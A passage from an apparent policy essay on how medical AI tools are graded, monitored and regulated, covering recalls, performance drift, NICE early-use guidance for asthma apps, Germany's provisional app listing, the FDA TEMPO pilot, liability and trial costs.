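Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A careful company may recall a product for a fault that a careless one would never notice, and software that misses cancers may never be recalled. Recall data are still informative. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 of the 182 came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route. In the data from Ren and colleagues, the most common problem reported for the 43 recalled devices was how people used them,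 which affected 12. A test on stored scans can't reveal such problems, but a usability study or a trial in a clinic might.

Neither team gave the devices evidence grades. Their results suggest that having no clinical testing is a warning sign, but they don't show that an A1 device is safer than a C1 device.

### What monitoring needs

Companies have to report serious harm to regulators, but they can only report harm that somebody notices. A tool that slowly gets worse may never cause an incident that anyone would report, so a hospital has to look for the decline.

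Checking how well a model performs in use requires outcome labels, which record what was really wrong with each patient. For a bleed detector, the radiologist's final report may be enough, and it arrives within hours. For a model that predicts ten-year heart risk, complete labels take ten years. Sepsis labels fall somewhere in between, because someone has to read each patient's notes and decide whether the patient had it. Billing codes take less work, but the dispute over Epic's first model was partly about whether they identify sepsis well enough.

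The hospital also needs a threshold for action, which is hard to set because the number of cases a tool catches varies by chance. Suppose a tool has a steady sensitivity of 80% and the hospital has 20 cases of sepsis a month. The tool will catch 16 on average, but anything from 13 to 19 would be normal. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, it would catch 14 on average, and no single month would reveal the change. Over a year, with 240 cases, the drop would be fairly clear, but by then the tool would have missed 24 more patients than it would have at 80%. With a stricter threshold, staff would detect the drop sooner, but they would also investigate, or switch off, a tool that was working properly.

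Somebody must then have the authority to stop the tool. In many hospitals, analysts see the figures, but the decision belongs to a clinical department that likes the tool or a manager who signed a three-year contract for it. It is better to name the person and agree on the threshold for stopping before the tool goes live. The hospital also needs a plan for working without the tool, and switching it off is also risky if staff have lost some of their skill.

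Even good labels can mislead, because a useful alert changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would get dangerously worse without treatment. A tool flags 80 of them and 90 other patients, so its sensitivity is 80%, and 47% of its alerts are correct. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 emergencies.

| | Without treatment | As the records show it |
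|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who had an emergency | 80 of 170 | 40 of 170 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 47% | 24% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The tool has prevented 40 emergencies, but its measured performance has got much worse. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch it off. Retraining the model on these records could be more dangerous, because the new version would associate these symptoms with recovery. It might then stop flagging patients who have them, and doctors might no longer treat those patients in time.

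The distortion can also make a tool seem to miss fewer cases than it does. If doctors order extra tests for flagged patients, they will find more disease in those patients, while some cases among the other patients are never recorded.

A hospital can get an undistorted figure by hiding the alerts for a small, randomly chosen share of patients and comparing the groups. This also shows whether the alerts help, but a hospital that believes in its tool may find it hard to justify hiding warnings. Recording what doctors did after each alert is easier and partly solves the problem, because a patient who was treated and recovered then doesn't automatically count as a false alarm.

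### Changes to grading that could help

Grades could have an expiry date. Lee and colleagues suggest that regulatory clearances should lapse if no confirming data arrive. Tinglong Dai, one of the group, called for approvals that "expire unless the evidence shows they actually work", according to Optometry Times (2025). An expiry date would be easier to introduce for grades, because it needs no change in the law. The GRASP grades for children's head injury rules rest on a search that ended in January 2019, so under a three-year limit they would have lapsed in 2022.

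Regrading mainly takes labour. If it took two days per tool, regrading every three years would occupy about four people full time for the roughly 1,200 distinct AI devices authorised in the United States. A health service or a professional body could staff that, but a few volunteers could not. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) includes living systematic reviews, which researchers keep updating as new studies appear, among the research that should continue after a device's launch. A grader could reuse much of the work in such a review. Grades for fixed tools such as the Ottawa knee rule could reasonably last longer, since only the patients and the practice around those tools can change.

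Graders could also attach each grade to a version. For example, Pedersen and colleagues tested version 2 of a product called GI Genius, and graders could specify that version in the grade. But most current software would then have no grade, or a very low one, because trials take years and updates take months. As a compromise, graders could let a new version keep the grade if the maker ran both versions on the same cases and published every disagreement between them. This would take fairly little effort for an image reader, but it would be less convincing for a language-model assistant, for the same reason that trial results are hard to carry over to a newer model.

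A third option is to make a high grade conditional on a local check, such as a silent run. This directly addresses differences between hospitals, but it is slow for small ones. With the usual minimum of 100 to 200 cases, a hospital with 20 cases of sepsis a month would need five to ten months, and a hospital with two a month would need at least four years. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar hospitals nearby, but the results would be less specific to each hospital.

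The most useful change would probably be to add a separate safety line next to the grade. It could read, "Version 2.1. No serious harm in 300 uses, upper limit 1%. Records checked for 30 days. 30 patients over 85, upper limit 10%. No children." A doctor could read this in ten seconds and see gaps in the evidence that the grade doesn't show.

AI for colonoscopy shows why benefit and harm need to be reported separately. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 17,604 examinations, reports adenomas in 29.5% of those with AI and 27.3% of those without. The rate for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, was about the same (5.6% and 5.7%). *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors with AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless, and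 warns of unnecessary procedures, extra cost and anxiety. A grade for better detection would include none of this. The American Gastroenterological Association weighed both benefit and harm. According to Zhou, it made no recommendation for or against the software because the evidence on cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

A safety line would take graders longer to write, and many papers don't report harms in enough detail to fill it in. It could also favour new tools unfairly. A new tool with no recorded harm in 50 uses would look safer than an older one with four cases in 20,000, even though the upper limit on the new tool's harm rate is 6%, compared with about 0.05% for the older one. Graders would therefore have to print the limit as well as the count.

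## Whether grades could replace approval

Hardly anyone wants to abolish approval for medical AI, but there are serious arguments for giving evidence grades a larger role. A grade might be enough without approval for low-risk tools, or it might help buyers choose among approved ones. It could also determine how widely hospitals may use a tool while evidence accumulates. Another view is that makers should prove benefit before sale, as drug companies do, which would give grades a much smaller role.

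### The four positions

Grades have the best chance of replacing approval for low-risk tools, because makers already sell many of these without outside review. A family doctor would learn more about a calculator from a published C1 grade, which means repeated external validation, than from a CE mark that its maker applied. Regulators would also have more time for dangerous products. But a regulator would still have to check, before sale, which tools are low-risk.

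If grades were added to approval, regulators would keep out faulty products and payers would reserve their money for tools that help. That might have spared American payers years of wasted spending on computer-aided mammography. But evidence for an A grade comes from routine use. If payers refuse to cover a tool until it has an A, too few hospitals will use it for researchers to study it.

Staged permission avoids this problem. A regulator or payer allows limited use while the maker collects results, then widens the permission or lets it lapse. Britain's commission on AI regulation proposed a version of this. The approach works only if the regulator or payer withdraws permission from tools that fail, even after doctors and patients have got used to them.

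The argument for requiring full proof before sale is that makers have the most reason to run a trial when they can't sell without one. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors value AI start-ups largely by milestones such as FDA clearance, and that insurers pay for cleared devices without evidence of better outcomes. A company that already has clearance therefore risks its income by running a trial that might fail. Bürger and colleagues describe a development cycle with randomised trials in the launch phase and surveillance afterwards. But requiring a trial before sale makes patients wait, and the software may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

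### Three arrangements already in use

NICE lets the British health service use some promising tools while their makers collect more data. Germany lists health apps provisionally on similar terms. In the United States, an FDA pilot called TEMPO lets selected makers supply devices for uses the agency hasn't authorised. The devices go to patients in ACCESS, a payment programme in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

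| | NICE early use | German provisional listing | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A NICE committee | The federal institute for drugs and devices | The FDA for the device, Medicare for the organisation providing care |
| What the maker gets | Access to health service funding for three years | Payment by insurers for 12 months, or at most 24 | Permission to supply the device within ACCESS |
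| Evidence due | Effects on patients, drop-out rates and use of health services | Proof of a medical benefit or better care | Outcome data from routine care, then an application for authorisation |
| What happens on failure | NICE may withdraw its guidance | The institute removes the app from the list | Medicare may expel the organisation, and the FDA may refuse authorisation |
| Normal device rules | Still apply | Still apply | The FDA may choose not to enforce some of them |

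### NICE and the asthma apps

NICE has one route for early use, when evidence is promising but incomplete, and another for routine use, when evidence is strong enough. In January 2026 it provisionally backed eight digital tools for asthma. McCarty (2026) reports in *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps for asthma* that their makers had three years to produce the missing evidence, and that full backing could open a market of more than five million patients.

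NICE's final guidance, *Digital technologies to support self-management of asthma* (2026), was published in May and lists seven tools that give patients an action plan, teach them about asthma and track their symptoms. Two more will be added once they have NHS England's approval for digital products and are available in the health service. AI products can take the same route, although NICE did not select these tools for using AI. Practice Business' *NICE Backs Digital Asthma Tools for NHS Use* reports that draft guidance recommends early use of ArtiQ.Spiro, which helps diagnose lung disease from breathing tests, and more research on four other products.

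The committee had five published studies of the asthma tools, only one of which was a randomised trial, along with 12 unpublished studies and five conference abstracts. It accepted this limited evidence partly because nobody had reported any harm and patients would still have regular reviews with a professional.

Five of the seven tools are self-certified class I devices, so NICE's committee may have been the first outside body to look closely at their clinical evidence. The assessment therefore adds a check that approval does not include, but the tools still need approval.

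The health service pays for the tools, but the companies must fund the research. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital technologies to support self-management of asthma* (2026) suggests comparing sites that offer a tool with similar sites that don't yet have it. Researchers would track asthma attacks, quality of life, hospital visits and how many people stop using the tool. NICE will check within six months that each company has arranged its research, then check again every year. A tool can't be recommended for routine use unless its company fills the essential gaps in the evidence.

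This is a sensible plan, but if NICE's backing persuades most clinics to adopt the tools, researchers will run out of clinics without them to use for comparison. Choosing at random which clinics start first would help. Withdrawing the guidance wouldn't take an app off the market, and a clinic with a long contract might go on paying for it. NICE advises buyers to keep this in mind when they negotiate.

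Early-use status also does not show which tool is good value. Asthmahub and RDMP, two of the seven tools, both have this status, but over three years Asthmahub would cost £29 per patient and RDMP would cost £652.

### Germany's record

Germany has had provisional listing since 2020. Doctors can prescribe a listed app, or patients can request it themselves, and the public insurers pay for it. The federal institute decides on each application within three months. Only apps in the lower risk classes can be listed provisionally, while class IIb apps need proof of benefit before they are listed.

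The main source on the results is the association of the insurers who pay for the apps (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026). By the end of 2025, the institute had listed 74 apps, only 14 of them with proof of benefit on entry. Of the 60 that started provisionally, 34 later became permanent, 16 were no longer listed because they couldn't prove a benefit, and 10 were still on trial.

About two-thirds of the 50 apps with a final decision succeeded, though a fifth of those had to accept limits on their original use. The insurers see this record as a reason to abolish provisional listing, but it can also be read more favourably. If every app had passed, the test would have seemed too easy. The institute also removed the apps that failed, whereas computer-aided mammography never faced a deadline like the one for provisionally listed apps.

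BVMed, which represents device makers, replies that even a provisional listing requires plausible signs of benefit, usually based on data. That is fair, but nearly a third of the apps that received a decision failed, so those signs evidently weren't a reliable guide.

The insurers have a stronger complaint about price. Makers set their own price for the first year, and in the latest year it averaged €544. The prices insurers later negotiated averaged €227 per quarter. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but the two sides usually agree on it only after the trial period, so insurers pay the higher price in the meantime and then have to claim back the difference. They had advanced €63 million in this way by the end of 2025. They spent another €56 million on high first-year prices, which makers don't have to repay. Some makers have become insolvent, and insurers can't recover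 the money those makers owe them.

The deadline has also been less strict in practice. Court cases kept some apps on trial for more than 24 months, and a few returned to the list after removal. Insurers had to keep paying the maker's price.

A lower price during the trial period would solve much of this while keeping the route open. Germany has instead chosen to link pay to results. From 2026, at least 20% of an app's price must depend on its results, according to GKV-Spitzenverband. Under draft rules, makers would report how much patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they say they feel. Insurers and makers both object that this creates paperwork without producing useful knowledge. They are probably right that the knowledge would not be useful, because people often seek help when they feel worst and would have improved anyway, and without a comparison group that improvement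 would be credited to the app.

### The American pilot

FDA's TEMPO pilot comes closest to replacing approval with evidence from use. In its notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the agency offers to consider not enforcing several requirements, including authorisation before sale, the rules for studies of unapproved devices, and the rules on informed consent and ethics review.

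The devices must not have the potential to pose serious risk, and a clinician must supervise the treatment. The FDA plans to accept up to about ten American makers in each of four areas: early heart and metabolic risk, established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, chronic muscle or joint pain, and depression or anxiety. Makers should have data showing that the device is adequately safe and a reasonable expectation that it could help. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence makers need.

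A maker in the pilot collects outcome data and reports regularly, perhaps every six months. Each maker proposes its own date for applying for authorisation, whereas makers in Germany face a common deadline. The permission covers only care within ACCESS, according to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, and taking part doesn't guarantee later authorisation.

Dexcom, the glucose sensor company, was chosen as the first participant in July 2026. Its programme combines health data with AI-generated insights and guidance. The FDA describes it as an aid in screening for diabetes and prediabetes that may also help people with prediabetes lower their blood sugar.

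ACCESS pays for measurable improvements in patients' health, which is a better target than the number of services delivered. But the FDA's notice doesn't require a comparison group. Suppose 1,000 people join because of a blood pressure reading of 150, although their usual average is 145. Their later readings will average about 145 even if the device does nothing, so the maker could report a fall of 5 points. Medicare plans to publish outcomes adjusted for patients' risk, which makes organisations easier to compare but doesn't remove this effect.

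By mid-September 2026, Medicare was also extending its ACCESS payment programme to more conditions (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). The first organisations had started only in July, and two months is too short to learn much about chronic disease.

### Private assurance in the United States

Private organisations could also judge medical AI tools. In December 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of hospitals, technology companies and others, proposed a national network of laboratories to test health AI. A laboratory could test a tool on data its maker had never seen, which a grader working from published papers can't do.

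The main objection was that the coalition's members include companies that sell AI and large hospitals that develop it. A start-up might have to pay a competitor, or a competitor's partner, to test its product. Republicans in Congress raised this concern in 2024, and officials in the Trump administration's health department later opposed giving the coalition a regulatory role. Separate funding and a ban on testing rivals' products would reduce this conflict of interest, but would exclude many of the organisations with the best data.

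The coalition has since worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. In September 2025 they published voluntary guidance on how hospitals should govern AI, check it locally, monitor it and report safety problems, and they planned to add a certification later. The certification would assess the hospital's procedures, so a well-run hospital could qualify while using tools supported by very little evidence.

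Voluntary standards can become hard to avoid. Medicare accepts Joint Commission accreditation as a sign that a hospital meets federal conditions, so hospitals that rely on this accreditation would have a strong reason to meet any AI requirement added to it. But neither Medicare nor the Joint Commission can authorise a device or order a recall.

### Proof as for medicines

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three phases of evidence. Before clearance, makers would test a device on stored data from diverse patients and report results by demographic group. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients, measuring safety and usability. The third phase, after clearance, would be a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, measuring outcomes such as survival.

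The order of the grades makes sense, but the numbers need more justification. The argument for 500 is that nearly three-quarters of the registered trials were smaller, which doesn't show that 500 is enough. By the rule of three, even after 500 uses without serious harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 0.6%. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group could reliably detect a fall in mortality from 10% to about 6.5%, a much larger effect than most software is likely to have.

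Applying the last phase to every product would also be wasteful. Testing the roughly 1,200 distinct AI devices on the FDA's list this way would take 2.4 million patients, many of them in trials of scanner software and measuring tools. The proposal would be much stronger if it reserved outcome trials for tools that claim better outcomes or could do serious harm.

A similar argument has started in Britain about public spending. GMJ News' *NHS £10bn AI Investment Lacks Robust Evidence Framework, BMJ Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that England is investing £10 billion and expects £41 billion in benefits. The BMJ argues that digital systems face far weaker evidence standards than medicines, which leaves nobody properly accountable for the results. The £41 billion is a forecast, like the decision-model predictions that the CHALICE rule would lead to fewer scans, and it could be wrong for the same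 reasons.

Drug-style trials may be too slow for software. *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, 2026) describes how the Health Foundation, a British charity, is working with others on faster methods. Faster evidence need not be weak. For example, introducing a tool at 40 hospitals in random order could give a useful answer within a year or so about common outcomes, such as missed fractures or waiting times.

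### What substitution would lose

If grades replaced approval, a new tool would start at C0 or C3 because it has no published record, and somebody would have to decide whether patients could use it. If they could, grading would not protect them when least is known about the tool. If the tool had to reach a minimum grade first, whoever enforced that minimum would be a regulator, and would soon need a regulator's powers to see unpublished data and stop sales.

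Abulibdeh and colleagues note that many poorer countries lack the capacity to assess AI and rely on decisions made in richer ones. These countries would learn more about a tool's benefit from a grade than from FDA clearance, especially if the grade listed where researchers had tested the tool. But they would still lose something if grades replaced approval, because a grade wouldn't show whether anyone had inspected the company.

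There is much less to lose from replacing approval with grades for paper rules, exempt software and self-certified apps. A compulsory grade might well be an improvement for these tools, even if the minimum requirement were only an honest external validation.

### Who would pay, and who would be liable

Grading is cheap compared with research. The four full-time graders that the American list might need would cost perhaps £400,000 a year, which is 0.004% of the £10 billion that England is investing. But everyone can read a published grade for free, so no single hospital has much reason to pay for it. Makers would pay, but they would choose the most generous grader if they could. NICE's arrangement, in which companies fund the studies and a public body judges them, seems better.

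The trials are the expensive part, and small firms would struggle most to pay for them. If a trial costs £500 per patient, 2,000 patients cost £1 million, which a large device company can absorb but a start-up may not be able to. Seven asthma apps tested separately, with 1,000 users and 1,000 comparison patients each, would need 14,000 people, but only 8,000 if they shared one comparison group. Public funding for the shared group would also give small firms a fairer chance without lowering the standard.

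In the United States, premarket approval protects makers from many injury claims under state law, but 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. Most medical AI devices have only clearance, so their makers would lose little protection from liability if a grade replaced it.

Hospitals and doctors might be more exposed to liability. Abulibdeh and colleagues want liability rules to make clear that using a poorly validated tool carries legal risk for providers. A public grade would make a case against a provider easier to argue, because a patient's lawyer could ask why the hospital used a C3 tool when an A2 tool was available. That might discourage careless buying, but it might also push hospitals towards the higher-graded tool when the lower-graded one suits their patients better.

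### Whether makers would stop at the minimum

Most makers would probably do as much research as the rules reward. In Germany, where apps could be listed provisionally, only 14 of 74 had proof of benefit when they were listed. Some of the other makers may have been unable to afford a trial without income from a listing, but the pattern is consistent with companies taking the easier route. This may be changing, since a third of the apps added in 2025 went straight onto the permanent list.

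A minimum grade would also give makers a reason to manipulate the evidence. One favourable observational study can earn an A2. Suppose a useless tool has a 10% chance of looking good in any one before-and-after comparison. If its maker runs five and publishes only the best, the chance of at least one favourable result is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Little depends on a GRASP grade at present, so few companies would bother to run five studies and publish only the most favourable one. They would if the grade decided whether they could sell their product. Registering studies before they start would expose most of this selective publication, because a grader could see that four of the five were never published. The law would have to require registration, because the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

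### What delay costs patients

Waiting for proof can lead to deaths that a working tool would have prevented. Suppose a new tool is equally likely to be good or bad. Full use prevents 100 deaths a year if the tool is good and causes 20 if it is bad. A trial takes two years and is always correct. The table shows the results over ten years.

| Policy | Deaths prevented if good | Deaths caused if bad | Average net deaths prevented |
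|---|---|---|---|
| Full use at once, with no trial | 1,000 | 200 | 400 |
| No use until a two-year trial ends | 800 | 0 | 400 |
| Use in a random half of hospitals for two years, then a decision | 900 | 20 | 440 |

With these figures, immediate use and waiting come out equal, and staged permission does slightly better because some patients benefit early while the other hospitals provide the comparison. Immediate use would look better if the tool were more likely to be good, and waiting would look better if a bad tool would cause more deaths.

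Immediate full use would beat all three, with an average of 480, if somebody could recognise a bad tool within two years and stop it. But once every hospital has the tool, no comparison group is left, and twenty extra deaths a year across a whole country would be almost impossible to notice.
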